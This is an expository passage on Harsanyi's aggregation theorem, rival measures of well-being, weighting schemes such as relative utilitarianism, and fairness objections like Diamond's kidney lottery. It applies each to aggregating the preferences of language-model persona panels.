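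Harsanyi could answer Sen briefly because he explained welfare in terms of preferences. In *Can There Be a Preference-Based Utilitarianism?*, Broome (2008) calls this view preferencism. It holds that what is good for people, and what is good overall, depends entirely on what people prefer, so there is no separate quantity for utility to mismeasure. But Broome shows that the view has to move far from people's actual choices to become plausible. Many preferences are hasty or ill informed, so preferencists appeal to those a person would have in ideal conditions. They must also exclude altruistic preferences and count only those that people have on their own behalf. And people can't form these preferences by asking what would be better for them, because the explanation would then be circular.

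Risse developed a related defence that understands well-being in terms of idealised desires. On either defence, a persona panel's raw answers are a poor measure of well-being. A forced choice between "A" and "B" does not idealise the persona's preferences, and many of the outcomes are not about the persona's own life. When a student persona prefers a 10% fall in global poverty to a kayak, we learn little from the size of that preference about how the student would fare.

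### Bernoulli's hypothesis

Even ideal preferences among sure outcomes only rank them. To get quantities of well-being, Broome uses an assumption that he traces to the eighteenth-century mathematician Daniel Bernoulli. Bernoulli's hypothesis, in Gustafsson and Kowalczyk's wording, is that one prospect is at least as good for someone as another exactly when its expected well-being is at least as great. Expected utility and expected well-being then rank prospects identically, so utility must be a linear function of well-being. Together with the premises and impartiality between people, Bernoulli's hypothesis gives utilitarianism.

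Taken at face value, the hypothesis is hard to believe. It implies that a coin toss between a well-being of 10 and a well-being of 0 is just as good for someone as a certain 5. Broome agrees that this looks wrong, because a safer prospect might well be better even if its expected well-being is lower.

His defence is to ask where the numbers 5 and 10 came from. Suppose a woman prefers history A to B and B to C, and finds B exactly as good as a gamble with a one-third chance of A and a two-thirds chance of C. Compared with B, the gamble is twice as likely to leave her with the worse history, C, as with the better one, A. Broome suggests we should therefore say that she prefers A to B twice as strongly as she prefers B to C. He compares this to a pair of scales, in which two one-pound objects balance one two-pound object. We could measure the square of weight instead, but that would be less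 natural.

If gambles define how much better one history is than another, Bernoulli's hypothesis is true by definition. If someone refuses double or quits, it follows that winning would be less than twice as far above losing as what they already have. Broome thinks preferencists may define degrees of goodness this way because we have no clear prior concept of them that could conflict with the definition. He thinks their real difficulty is comparing degrees of preference between people.

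The drawback is that how we ought to treat people then depends partly on a convention of measurement. Broome openly accepts this. But the comparison with weight is less reassuring here, because squaring the vNM utilities before adding them up can change who gets the clinic, whereas measuring parcels in squared pounds would not change which ones anyone ought to post.

Broome's *Bernoulli, Harsanyi and the Principle of Temporal Good* (1992) further supports the hypothesis by extending Harsanyi's reasoning from different people to different times in a life. But adding up good over time is open to dispute. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note that when well-being is measured in years of life, adding it over time rules out diminishing returns to living longer.

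Gustafsson and Kowalczyk also suggest an indirect argument for the hypothesis. Suppose Ann's utility is the square root of her well-being and Bob's utility equals his well-being. Impartiality requires that Ann having 5 units of well-being and Bob 0 is as good as Bob having 5 and Ann 0, so Bob's weight must be 0.45 times Ann's. But the same requirement for 10 units makes his weight 0.32 times hers. No weights satisfy both, so the premises and impartiality together imply that everyone has the same attitude to risk in well-being. Neutrality seems the natural candidate for that shared attitude because it is neither cautious nor bold.

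That argument is easier to accept when the individual rankings describe what is good for people, as Gustafsson and Kowalczyk interpret them, because there could be a single correct attitude to risk even if people's own attitudes vary. When the rankings are people's preferences, as in a persona panel, the argument is better read as a reason to doubt that the premises and impartiality can all hold, because people are not all equally cautious.

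In *Welfare vs. Utility*, Dietrich (2025) treats vNM utility as a combination of a person's welfare and their attitude to risk in welfare. He constructs a separate measure of welfare that relies only on ordinal evidence, such as choices or people's reports of which situation is better. On this measure, Harsanyi's theorem supports prioritarianism. Dietrich argues that Harsanyi reached utilitarianism by tacitly making society neutral to risk in welfare, which overrules people's own attitudes. He proposes that society adopt the average of those attitudes instead.

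### Is the question about words?

Greaves defends Harsanyi by denying that Sen's question had a definite answer. She imagines a mover asking whether a cubic box that is "twice as big" as another needs a doorway twice as wide. Everyone can tell which box is bigger, but ordinary usage doesn't settle whether "twice as big" refers to side length, face area or volume. The doorway needs to be twice as wide only if it refers to side length. Greaves thinks that "well-being" was similar, at least before the 1940s. People could say which life was better for someone, but their usage didn't settle which of several quantities they meant when they said how much better.

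In that case, Harsanyi should have said that he was choosing one of the permissible meanings of "well-being". Physics textbooks likewise choose one meaning of "mass", a word Newton's followers used without distinguishing two quantities that relativity separates. Once Harsanyi has defined well-being in terms of gambles, the theorem shows that a weighted form of utilitarianism is true if the premises are true. Greaves accepts that the theorem does not show that the weights are equal.

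Much depends on whether there is a good rival way to measure well-being. Greaves considers three:

- counting the distinguishable levels of happiness between two states, if happiness is all that matters and comes in discrete steps
- using the natural scale of whatever happiness consists of in the body, such as a hormone level or the firing rate of certain neurons
- splitting a life into separate goods, such as health and housing, and finding a scale on which their contributions simply add up

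She doubts each of them. There is no particular reason for the number of steps between two levels of happiness to match how much the difference matters, whereas a scale built from gambles is at least connected to how much people's gains and losses matter.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk describe a rival measure that is harder to dismiss. We can rank changes directly, judging for example that moving from the bus line to the park would be a bigger improvement for the nurse than moving from the park to the clinic. If these judgements are consistent enough, they give a full numerical scale without any mention of risk. A cautious nurse could judge the second change to be bigger yet choose among gambles as if the first were. Greaves relies on judgements about changes when she says it is a platitude that a hundred dollars improves a person's well-being more on the breadline than in comfort. If such judgements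 are precise enough to conflict with choices among gambles, then Sen's question of whether the summed numbers measure well-being is meaningful after all. It is unclear whether they are that precise, and Greaves's defence seems to me to depend on the answer.

### A utilitarian who accepts the premises

Fleurbaey and Mongin take the opposite approach to Greaves. They grant Sen an independent measure of well-being and ask what follows if a classical utilitarian, who ranks sure outcomes by total well-being, also accepts Harsanyi's premises. The only link they assume between a person's well-being and preferences is that both put sure outcomes in the same order. Their crucial assumption is that the utilitarian can extend the ranking of sure outcomes to lotteries in a way that satisfies the expected-utility axioms and Pareto indifference.

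The square-root example shows how much this assumption excludes. The utilitarian considers both people being at 5 as good as one being at 10 and the other at 0, whichever of them gets the 10. The expected-utility axioms then imply that a coin toss to decide who gets the 10 is also as good as both being at 5. But each person finds the toss as good as 2.5 for certain, so by Pareto indifference the toss is as good as both being at 2.5. The utilitarian can't accept both conclusions, because total well-being is half as large when both are at 2.5 as when both are at 5.

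The general proof uses the same conflict. Moving a unit of well-being from one person to another leaves the total unchanged, so the utilitarian is indifferent to it. Harsanyi's theorem implies that the weighted sum of vNM utilities must stay unchanged too, whatever level of well-being each person starts from. If the possible outcomes vary enough, this can only happen if a unit of well-being always adds the same amount to a person's utility. Utility is therefore a linear function of well-being, and any other aggregate that satisfies the premises is also a weighted sum of well-being.

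This result closes the gap that Sen identified, but only for people who are already classical utilitarians. A prioritarian has no reason to grant that ranking by total well-being is compatible with the premises, and can use the proof to argue in reverse that if people are cautious about their own well-being, anyone who accepts the premises must reject classical utilitarianism. Fleurbaey and Mongin say they are answering Sen's critique rather than establishing utilitarianism. They see rejecting the premises as the more serious way to avoid the conclusion.

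Greaves objects that if "well-being" has no definite quantity apart from gambles, then their mathematical symbol for it has no interpretation. The two defences rest on incompatible assumptions, so a defender of Harsanyi has to choose between them. Persona panels also face a technical obstacle, because Fleurbaey and Mongin's version for lotteries over an arbitrary list of outcomes assumes Independent Prospects, which fails for the town's three personas and three projects.

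### What the dispute means for a preference target

A designer who only wants a model to follow people's preferences makes no claim about total well-being, so Sen's objection to that claim does not apply. But when people's preferences conflict, the designer still uses differences in utility to decide between them, and those differences partly reflect attitudes to risk.

In a hypothetical example, a nurse and a shopkeeper each have utilities scaled from 0 to 1. The clinic is best for the nurse and the bus line is worst, while the reverse is true for the shopkeeper. In well-being, the park would put each of them 40% of the way from their worst project to their best. The table compares the park and the clinic when "cautious" means that utility is the square root of this fraction.

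| | Park: nurse + shopkeeper | Clinic: nurse + shopkeeper | Higher total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither is cautious | 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8 | 1 + 0 = 1 | Clinic |
| Only the shopkeeper is cautious | 0.4 + 0.63 = 1.03 | 1 + 0 = 1 | Park |
| Only the nurse is cautious | 0.63 + 0.4 = 1.03 | 1 + 0 = 1 | Park |

The town is choosing between two projects whose outcomes are certain, and each person's benefit from each project is the same in every row. Only the difference in caution changes the decision. More caution gives more weight to the preference of the shopkeeper, who wants a middling option rather than the worst one, and less to that of the nurse, who wants the best option rather than a middling one. The nurse could reasonably question whether a reluctance to gamble has any bearing on the strength of someone's claim to a clinic.

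The designer's best answer appeals to the theorem's premises. A model that ignores people's attitudes to risk will sometimes choose an option that all of them like less than an alternative, and using vNM utilities prevents this. Suppose a model maximises the total well-being of two people, each with a vNM utility equal to the square root of their well-being. It will choose a coin toss that puts one of them at 11 and the other at 0 over an option that puts both at 5, because the total is 11 rather than 10. Both people would rather have 5 for certain, which gives each a utility of 2.24, compared with an expected utility of 1.66 from the toss. This is a good reason to use vNM utilities if the model will often choose among risky options on people's behalf, but a weaker one if it mostly settles disputes over nearly certain outcomes, where there is no shared attitude to risk to respect.

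Also, only a designer who has measured utilities with gambles can give this answer. *Weighted Utilitarianism, Edgeworth, and the Market* instead bases intensity on the smallest improvement that a person reliably notices. A Bradley–Terry fit to choices among sure outcomes is closer to this method than to measurement with gambles, since it also infers the size of a difference from how consistently someone detects it. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out that counting noticeable steps assigns a more sensitive person a larger gain from the same improvement in circumstances. A designer might defend that as a way to settle conflicts, but couldn't claim that it avoids unanimous objections to a gamble unless the fitted utilities also predicted how the personas choose among lotteries.

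## Where equal weights would come from

A designer who has measured every persona's utilities with gambles still has to choose the weights, because any positive weights are compatible with the theorem's three premises. Whatever the weights, each persona's preferences stay the same, and the weighted sum ranks lotteries by expected value and follows the personas wherever they agree. With three personas, for example, weights of 1, 1,000 and 1 satisfy the premises just as equal weights do.

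The choice of weights matters whenever personas disagree. Three personas rate two outcomes as follows.

| | Persona 1 | Persona 2 | Persona 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |
| B | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.30 |
| B, with persona 2's scale doubled | 0 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.50 |

A has the higher mean. Doubling persona 2's scale changes none of its preferences between lotteries but gives B the higher mean, as does any increase of more than a sixth. In general, A wins if persona 1's weight is greater than 0.6 times persona 2's plus 0.3 times persona 3's, and the theorem's premises have no bearing on whether this condition holds.

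*Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) makes the same point about a later version of the theorem, which can guarantee equal weights only if the utility scales mean something beyond each person's preferences. *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (2026) traces the freedom in the weights to the choice of a common unit for everyone's gains, since many units are valid and each leads to different weights. Harsanyi thought the weights could have an objective basis or depend on value judgements, according to how much factual information about people was available.

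### Weights that don't depend on what people want

In 1986 Sen asked for a derivation of utilitarianism in which the weights are independent of the utilities they multiply and, in particular, all equal 1. Mongin (1994), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, agrees that Harsanyi's original result doesn't provide this. A utilitarian gives everyone the same weight before learning what they want, whereas the theorem allows the weights to depend on people's preferences. In *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism*, Börgers and Choo (2017) note that someone who ranks a certain option above another could get almost no weight, on the grounds that this shows bad taste, and that someone whose preferences are very different from everyone else's could get extra weight, in order to protect minorities.

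Ruling out such aggregates requires moving from Harsanyi's single-profile setting to a multi-profile one. A profile is a list with one utility function for each member. In Harsanyi's setting, the members' preferences are given, and the theorem describes an aggregate ranking for them. A multi-profile theorem instead describes a rule that produces a ranking for any profile.

Anonymity, the usual condition of equal treatment, requires the ranking to stay the same if members swap utility functions. For example, if personas 1 and 2 swapped their utilities in the table, the rule would have to rank A and B as before. The condition makes sense only when there is more than one profile, because a single profile doesn't include the swapped case.

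Mongin uses this to criticise two shortcuts to equal weights. In 1977 Harsanyi simply required the function that combines the utilities to be symmetric. But he had derived that function from one profile, and it could differ for another, so it would be symmetric only by chance. Other writers rescale people's utilities until every weight is 1, which only moves the unequal weights into the scales. Mongin objects that nothing in the premises allows a separate rescaling for each person.

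### Mongin's multi-profile theorem

Mongin considers a rule that ranks lotteries over at least three outcomes for every possible profile of vNM utilities. He imposes three conditions:

- Every ranking that the rule produces satisfies the expected-utility axioms.
- The rule satisfies Pareto indifference for every profile.
- The ranking of two lotteries depends only on the members' utilities for those two lotteries. This is a version of independence of irrelevant alternatives, a condition from the economist Kenneth Arrow's work on voting.

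Mongin proves that the rule must then use the same weights for every profile and that these weights are unique up to a common factor. Strong Pareto makes them positive, and anonymity makes them equal.

The proof first shows that a lottery's rank depends only on the list of utilities it gives the members. This follows from Pareto indifference and independence of irrelevant alternatives, and it reduces the rule to a single ranking of these lists. Mixing two lotteries also mixes their lists, so the ranking of lists satisfies the expected-utility axioms too. Any such ranking has a utility function that is a weighted sum of the utilities in the list, plus a constant. The same ranking of lists applies to every profile, so the weights are the same for every profile.

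This answers Sen's demand, but the rule now depends on utility numbers and not just preferences. Doubling persona 2's scale creates a new profile. With equal weights, the rule ranks A first in the old profile and B first in the new one, although persona 2's preferences are the same in both. Using the rule therefore means assuming that the larger numbers show persona 2 gains more from B, and someone has to justify that assumption.

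Requiring the rule to ignore any rescaling of one member's utilities does not solve the problem. Mongin shows that this requirement, combined with strong Pareto and independence of irrelevant alternatives, leaves only dictatorship, in which the aggregate follows one member's strict preferences whatever the others want. If two members with positive weights disagree, stretching one member's scale far enough reverses the ranking, so at most one member can have any weight.

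The later work by d'Aspremont and Mongin stays closer to Harsanyi's setting. They keep everyone's preferences fixed and vary only the vNM utilities that describe them, so they don't need to say how the aggregate would rank lotteries if people had different preferences. But they replace Pareto indifference with a stronger condition, relative neutrality. It requires the rule to rank two pairs of lotteries the same way whenever both pairs have the same two lists of utilities, even if the lists come from different descriptions. They also assume that the available lotteries can produce a wide enough range of utilities, a weaker assumption than Independent Prospects. Adding anonymity and a strict Pareto condition then gives an unweighted sum of utilities.

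In this version the profiles differ only in their scales, so the rule's dependence on scale is easier to see. For the same personas, the rule can rank A first under one description and B first under another. d'Aspremont and Mongin conclude that, from an ethical point of view, the restated theorem does no better or worse than earlier axiomatic arguments for utilitarianism.

### Does the theorem presuppose interpersonal comparisons?

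Both papers also prove that, if the ranking depends only on the lists of utilities, the independence axiom is equivalent to a condition on comparisons between people. Under this condition, the ranking stays the same if everyone's utilities are multiplied by the same number, or if a constant is added to anyone's, but it may change if only one person's utilities are multiplied. Anyone who accepts the premises in this form is therefore committed to comparing one person's gains with another's. Philosophers disagree about how these comparisons enter Harsanyi's argument.

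Broome thinks Harsanyi assumes from the start that one person's gains can be compared with another's losses. Completeness requires the aggregate to rank every pair of options, including pairs in which one option is better for Ann and the other is better for Bob, and ranking those requires weighing Ann's gain against Bob's loss. On this view the theorem shows what form such comparisons must take, but not that they are possible. Mongin agrees that the premises contain a hidden assumption of this kind, but he doubts that it lies in completeness alone. An aggregate could compare some gains and losses consistently without being able to compare all of them.

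The philosopher Richard Jeffrey took the comparisons to be a result of the theorem. In a 1971 passage that Gustafsson and Kowalczyk quote, he wrote that the comparisons can be derived from people's rankings together with a social ranking that is "judged to be fair". If the social ranking treats a certain gain for Ann as exactly making up for a certain loss for Bob, we can infer the exchange rate between their utilities.

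Nebel (2022), in *Aggregation Without Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-Being*, rejects both views and sides with Harsanyi, who thought the theorem would hold even if no comparisons were possible. Nebel treats the weights as constants with units. A courier might charge 2 dollars per kilogram plus 3 dollars per metre without believing that a kilogram is more or less than a metre. Similarly, one weight can convert Ann's utility into overall value and another can convert Bob's, with no direct comparison between the two.

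None of these views helps someone who wants equal weights. If Nebel is right, a weighted sum doesn't require comparisons, but calling its weights equal still does. The courier's rates of 2 and 3 become 2 and 0.03 if parcels are measured in centimetres, so it makes no sense to ask whether a fair courier would set them equal. Jeffrey's derivation starts from a social ranking that people already judge to be fair, which is what the designer of a persona panel is trying to find. If Broome is right that the premises assume comparisons, they still don't determine which comparisons are correct.

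### Impartiality between levels of well-being

The most direct way to get equal weights is to add the principle of impartiality, on which it doesn't matter who has which level of well-being. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk first choose utility scales for Ann and Bob that already include the weights, so that the aggregate is $u_A+u_B$. They then compare an outcome in which Ann is at level $w$ and Bob is at level $v$ with one in which they trade places. By impartiality the two are equally good, so

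$$u_A(w)+u_B(v)=u_A(v)+u_B(w)$$

Rearranging gives $u_B(v)-u_B(w)=u_A(v)-u_A(w)$. Moving either Ann or Bob from $w$ to $v$ therefore adds the same amount to the total, so they have equal weights on a shared scale.

This argument needs only comparisons of levels, such as the judgment that Ann and Bob are equally well off. We don't need a prior measure of how much better off one is than the other, because the gambles supply the sizes of the gains. In the town example, suppose that the nurse would be as well off with the bus line as the student with the park, and that the two would be equally well off with the clinic. The student's 0.7 for the clinic must then equal the nurse's 1, so we should multiply all the student's utilities by 1.43. If the driver's scale stays the same, the totals become 2.0 for the clinic, 1.4 for the park and 1.63 for the bus line, which moves the bus line from last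 place to second.

The drawback is that someone has to make these judgements about levels, and a persona panel doesn't collect them. Each persona ranks outcomes from its own position, and its answers don't show how well off it is compared with anyone else. The principle also requires everyone to have the same attitude to risk in well-being, as the case of Ann and her square-root utility showed.

### An equal chance of being anyone

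Harsanyi had given another argument for averaging in 1953, two years before the aggregation theorem. His impartial-observer theorem concerns someone who must rank outcomes without knowing who they will be. The observer has an equal chance of taking each person's place and would take on that person's tastes as well as their circumstances. If the observer satisfies the expected-utility axioms, the value of an outcome $x$ is

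$$V(x)=\frac{1}{n}\big(v(x,1)+\dots+v(x,n)\big)$$

where $v(x,i)$ is the observer's utility for living as person $i$ when $x$ happens. Harsanyi claimed that rational impersonal preferences must follow the arithmetical mean "without any additional ethical postulates", in a passage that the forum post *Harsanyi's simple “proof” of utilitarianism* quotes.

However, $v(x,i)$ is the observer's utility and not person $i$'s. Harsanyi connects the two with a principle of acceptance, by which an observer who was certain to become person $i$ would rank lotteries exactly as person $i$ does. This makes $v(x,i)$ equal to $a_iu_i(x)+b_i$ for some positive $a_i$ and some $b_i$. Leaving out the constants, the observer ranks outcomes by

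$$\frac{1}{n}\big(a_1u_1(x)+\dots+a_nu_n(x)\big)$$

The factor $1/n$ comes from the equal chances, but the numbers $a_1,\dots,a_n$ depend on how the observer compares one person's life with another's. The result is a weighted average unless the people's utility scales already match those comparisons.

Mongin (2001), in *The Impartial Observer Theorem of Social Ethics*, argues that this is where the theorem falls short of utilitarianism. Two observers can accept everyone's preferences and still disagree about whether it is better to be Ann with an apple or Bob with a strawberry, in which case each has a separate set of weights. To get one formula for everybody, Harsanyi needs all observers to make the same comparisons between lives, and Mongin finds no adequate defence of that assumption. An earlier version by the economist William Vickrey avoids these comparisons because its observer is ignorant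 only of their own future income. But Mongin points out that it yields a shared formula only if everyone has the same preferences about risk, and that people who judge others' positions by their own tastes are hardly impartial.

If observers disagree, one might try to combine their rankings. Greaves and Lederman (2017), in *Aggregating extended preferences*, show that this leads to a problem related to Arrow's impossibility theorem. They recommend giving up independence of irrelevant alternatives, a condition of Mongin's multi-profile theorem.

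The equal chances can also be disputed. Mongin separates Harsanyi's move from impartiality to ignorance from his move from ignorance to equal probabilities. The second move relies on the old and much-criticised principle that someone with no information should treat all possibilities as equally likely. The philosopher John Rawls thought that such an observer shouldn't use probabilities and should instead make the worst position as good as possible. *What is the general Welfare?* (2025) contrasts Harsanyi's approach, which treats people equally before they know their positions, with Rawls's, which protects them from extreme deprivation afterwards.

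A mean-utility target resembles Harsanyi's thought experiment. If a researcher draws one persona at random and records its utility for an outcome, the expected value is the panel's mean. When the panel is representative, the draw approximates an equal chance of being anyone in the population. But the random draw only supplies the factor $1/n$. Doubling persona 2's scale raises the expected utility of B from 0.3 to 0.5, although each persona is still equally likely to be drawn. Harsanyi's observer would have to decide whether life as persona 2 really improves that much under B. A researcher who averages the raw numbers sets every $a_i$ to 1 without making that decision.

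A researcher could instead ask a language model to play the observer and judge, for example, whether it is better to be the nurse in a town without a clinic or the student in a town without a bus line. Enough such answers would determine the weights, but they would be one observer's weights, and a second model might produce different ones.

The researcher could also let the randomly drawn persona choose the outcome. In the rescaling example, B would then win with probability 2/3 and A with probability 1/3, their shares of the vote, whatever the scales. But this procedure ignores how much each persona cares, and it can miss good compromises. For example, three personas might each assign a utility of 1 to a different favourite, 0 to the other two favourites, and 0.9 to a compromise. All three would then prefer the compromise to the draw, whose expected utility is 1/3 for each of them.

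### Giving everyone the same range

In *Relative Utilitarianism*, Dhillon and Mertens (1999) set each person's worst outcome to 0 and best outcome to 1, then add up the utilities. This fixes the scales without anyone having to compare lives. The table for the three town projects uses this scaling. If A and B are the only outcomes, everyone gives their preferred outcome 1 and the other 0, so relative utilitarianism becomes majority voting and B wins by two votes to one.

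Dhillon and Mertens derive the rule from weakened versions of Arrow's axioms. They mainly weaken independence of irrelevant alternatives, dropping the requirement that the social ranking ignore differences in how strongly people prefer one option to another. They argue that if preferences are the only evidence of strength, we can judge how strongly someone prefers one option to another only by comparing both with further options. A rule that uses this evidence can't ignore those further options.

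Börgers and Choo give a simpler set of axioms based on rates of exchange. They ask how much of one member's chance of getting a favourite outcome rather than a least favourite one the aggregate would give up to increase another member's chance. Besides strong Pareto and the expected-utility axioms, they use three conditions:

- Separability: the rate between two members depends only on those two members' preferences.
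- Invariance: the rate stays the same if preferences change only about outcomes that every member considers equivalent to some lottery over the remaining outcomes.
- Anonymity: the aggregate treats members symmetrically.

Separability rules out giving extra weight to members with unusual preferences, and invariance, together with the other axioms, rules out giving less weight to members with bad taste. The proof requires at least three members and more than six times as many outcomes as members, so a panel of 200 personas would need more than 1,200 outcomes.

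Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, reach the same rule from a single profile, contrary to Mongin's claim that equal weights require comparisons across profiles. They measure how strongly a person prefers one lottery to another as a difference in the probability of getting that person's best outcome rather than their worst. Their impartiality axiom requires the aggregate to be indifferent between two lotteries when two people have opposing preferences of equal strength and everyone else is indifferent. If that strength is $d$ and the two people's weights are $w_j$ and $w_k$, then $w_jd-w_kd=0$, so the weights are equal. Independent Prospects guarantees that such a pair of lotteries exists for any two people.

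The equality in this argument comes from how Karni and Weymark measure strength of preference. They call this a normative judgement that treats people as though they had equal capacities for well-being, even if they don't. That is attractive to a designer who doesn't want to decide who is capable of greater happiness, but less so when people have very different amounts at stake. A resident who would barely notice which project the town builds gets the same range from 0 to 1 as one whose survival depends on the clinic.

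The main objection is that adding an outcome can change the ranking of the others. Suppose the town's list also includes a hospital. The nurse finds the clinic exactly as good as a gamble with a 40% chance of the hospital and a 60% chance of the bus line. The student finds the hospital as bad as the park, and the driver finds it as bad as the clinic, so only the nurse's scale has to change.

| Persona | Clinic | Park | Bus line | Hospital |
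|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retired nurse | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0 | 1 |
| Student | 0.7 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Delivery driver | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Mean | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| Mean without the hospital | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.40 | |

Adding the hospital reverses the order of the other three projects, even though the hospital ranks last and nobody's preferences among those three have changed. Karni and Weymark accept that such reversals are arguably unsatisfactory, and note that the Borda rule, which ordinary preference training approximates, can also rank options differently when the list changes.

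There are other ways to choose a common unit. *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* treats relative utilitarianism and Harsanyi's weighted sum as the same kind of aggregation with different implicit units. *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) uses another method to derive unique weights from vNM preferences alone. Preferences can therefore determine the weights, but only once someone has chosen a method on other grounds.

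In a persona panel, the researcher writes the list of outcomes and so controls the endpoints of every scale. If the list includes an asteroid impact, as Mazeika and colleagues' does, most personas will probably have the same worst outcome, and adding another local project is unlikely to change anyone's range. But if a persona dreads the asteroid more than the others do, relative to its other concerns, its scaled utilities for the clinic, the park and the bus line will be closer together, and it will have less influence over which one the town builds.

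## Thought experiments about fairness and chance

Even with the right weights, an average of utilities does not reflect how chances are divided among people. The economist Peter Diamond objected to Harsanyi on this ground in a 1967 comment. Bradley and Stefánsson (2023), in *Fairness and risk attitudes*, illustrate the objection with a single donated kidney and two patients, Ann and Bob, who need it equally, would benefit equally and have waited equally long. The hospital can give the kidney to one of them or toss a fair coin. Each patient's utility is 1 with the kidney and 0 without it.

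| | Ann's expected utility | Bob's expected utility | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give it to Ann | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Give it to Bob | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Toss a coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The three options score equally on a mean-utility target. Diamond thought the toss was better than giving the kidney to Ann, because it gives Bob a "fair shake", and many people agree.

They may agree for different reasons. After a ship sank in 1841, a seaman called Holmes helped force passengers out of an overloaded longboat. The judge at his trial held that the crew should have drawn lots. Epstein and Segal (1992), in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, find two arguments in the judge's words: a lottery puts people with equal rights on an equal footing, and it guards against "partiality and oppression". Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2012), in *Decide as You Would with Full Information!*, draw a similar distinction,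 taken from the philosopher David Wasserman. On the prophylactic view, a lottery is fair because it prevents favouritism. On the distributive view, a chance of getting the kidney is itself valuable, and the hospital can divide that chance equally even though it can't divide the kidney.

Only the distributive view is a problem for Harsanyi, because a utilitarian can recommend lotteries as a way to keep officials honest. The thought experiment therefore has to stipulate that the hospital is impartial and that everyone knows it, and I doubt that our intuitions fully reflect this.

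### The axiom that Diamond's judgement breaks

A preference for the toss is consistent with most of the theorem's premises. Ann and Bob each value a half chance of the kidney at 0.5, as the individual premise requires. The Pareto premise is silent, because Ann would rather have the kidney for certain and Bob would rather have the toss. Putting the toss first and the two sure assignments joint second is complete and transitive, and it doesn't violate continuity. The conflict is with independence:

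1. The patients have equal claims, so the aggregate is indifferent between Ann getting the kidney and Bob getting it.
2. Combine each of these outcomes with a 50% chance that Ann gets it. Independence covers ties as well as preferences, so the aggregate must still be indifferent.
3. The first combination gives Ann the kidney for certain, and the second is the coin toss. The aggregate must therefore be indifferent between those two.

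The same argument applies to aggregates other than the mean. One that scored each outcome by the lower of the two utilities, or by the sum of their square roots, would also be indifferent, since every possible result leaves one patient at 1 and the other at 0. Bradley and Stefánsson make the general point that a theory can't rank the toss higher if it first values final outcomes without regard to their chances and then combines those values. Diamond's case is therefore an objection to the collective premise, and switching from the mean to a more egalitarian score for outcomes doesn't answer it.

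### Multiplying expected utilities

Epstein and Segal accept Diamond's judgement and work out what an aggregate that respects it would look like. They keep the individual premise, strong Pareto and the other expected-utility axioms for the aggregate, but replace independence with two conditions:

- Mixture symmetry: if the aggregate is indifferent between two lotteries, it doesn't care which of them gets the likelier side of a biased coin. A one-third chance for Ann and two-thirds for Bob is as good as the reverse.
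- Randomisation preference: if the aggregate is indifferent between two lotteries but one member prefers the first and another prefers the second, an even chance of the two is strictly better than either.

They prove that an aggregate satisfies all these conditions exactly when it ranks lotteries by a certain kind of quadratic function of the members' expected utilities. The function may contain squares and products of expected utilities as well as the expected utilities themselves. It must increase with each member's expected utility, and if two different lists of expected utilities are equally good, it must rank an even mixture of them above both.

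For two people, the simplest example is the product

$$W(L)=U_A(L)\times U_B(L)$$

Giving the kidney to Ann scores $1\times0=0$, and the toss scores $0.5\times0.5=0.25$. A biased coin that favours either patient by two to one scores 0.22, so the fair coin is best. The product equals the square of the mean minus the variance. All three options in the table have the same mean, and the toss scores highest because it has no variance in expected utility between the patients.

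The order of calculation matters. If the hospital multiplied the utilities in each final outcome and then took the expected value, the toss would score 0, because one patient always ends up with nothing. The Nash bargaining solution also multiplies expected utilities, measured as gains, so both rules break independence for the same reason. Epstein and Segal regard breaking independence as a merit.

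The product ranks one lottery above another whenever Ann and Bob both strictly prefer it, but it violates strong Pareto when one of their utilities is zero. If Bob has no chance of the kidney, the product is 0 whether Ann's chance is 100% or 10%. Epstein and Segal avoid this by using scales on which every utility is positive, but then the choice of zero affects the ranking. Suppose a third option is a drug that gives each patient a utility of 0.4. Its product is 0.16, which is higher than the 0 for giving the kidney to Ann. If we add 1 to all the utilities, the drug scores $1.4\times1.4=1.96$ and giving the kidney to Ann scores $2\times1=2$, so Ann's option now ranks higher. Adding a constant to the utilities doesn't change how a sum ranks the options, so a designer who switched to the product would have to justify a zero point for every persona as well as a common unit.

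Mixture symmetry is also open to question. If equal claims justify swapping the probabilities of two lotteries, the same reasoning seems to justify swapping the first two probabilities when there are three equally good lotteries. Epstein and Segal show that this extension would make randomising worthless. They reject it because the third lottery can favour one person. For example, if the first lottery gives the kidney to Ann and the other two give it to Bob, swapping the first two probabilities no longer treats Ann and Bob alike. That answer seems fair, but it shows that the intuition behind the axiom must be applied carefully.

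### Tossing the coin again

Harsanyi did not accept that the independence axiom could apply to individuals but not to society. The usual rationale for the axiom is that the coin can't land both heads and tails, so what would have happened on tails makes no difference to what Ann and Bob have after heads. Segal's *Randomization and Fairness* summarizes Harsanyi's reply to Diamond, which is that lotteries don't create equal allocations because one person ends up with the good and the other doesn't.

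Harsanyi appears to be right once the coin has landed, because the product then leads to endless tossing. If the coin lands for Ann, giving her the kidney scores 0, while tossing again scores 0.25. A hospital that reapplies the formula after each toss will therefore keep tossing and never give anyone the kidney.

Epstein and Segal reply that the hospital should judge each remaining option as part of the whole plan, including the branch that didn't happen, in which Bob would have got the kidney, rather than start afresh. Giving the kidney to Ann completes a plan in which each patient had an even chance, which scores $0.5\times0.5=0.25$. A second toss would complete a plan in which Ann had a 25% chance and Bob had 75%, which scores only $0.25\times0.75\approx0.19$, so the hospital should give the kidney to Ann.

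In another example, starting afresh would break a promise. Two people are to share one indivisible unit of health, worth 10 to whoever gets it, and two units of money. One unit of money is worth 2 to either person, and both units together are worth 3. The plan that maximizes the product of their expected utilities is to toss a coin for the health and give each person one unit of money.

Suppose person 1 wins the toss. Keeping to the plan scores $12\times2=24$, but giving all the money to person 2 scores $10\times3=30$, so a planner who starts afresh takes the winner's money away. A planner who takes the unrealised branch into account uses the formula $u_1u_2+12u_1+2u_2$, under which the original plan scores 172 and the change scores 156. Person 1 gets extra weight because the other branch would have been much worse for person 1 than for person 2.

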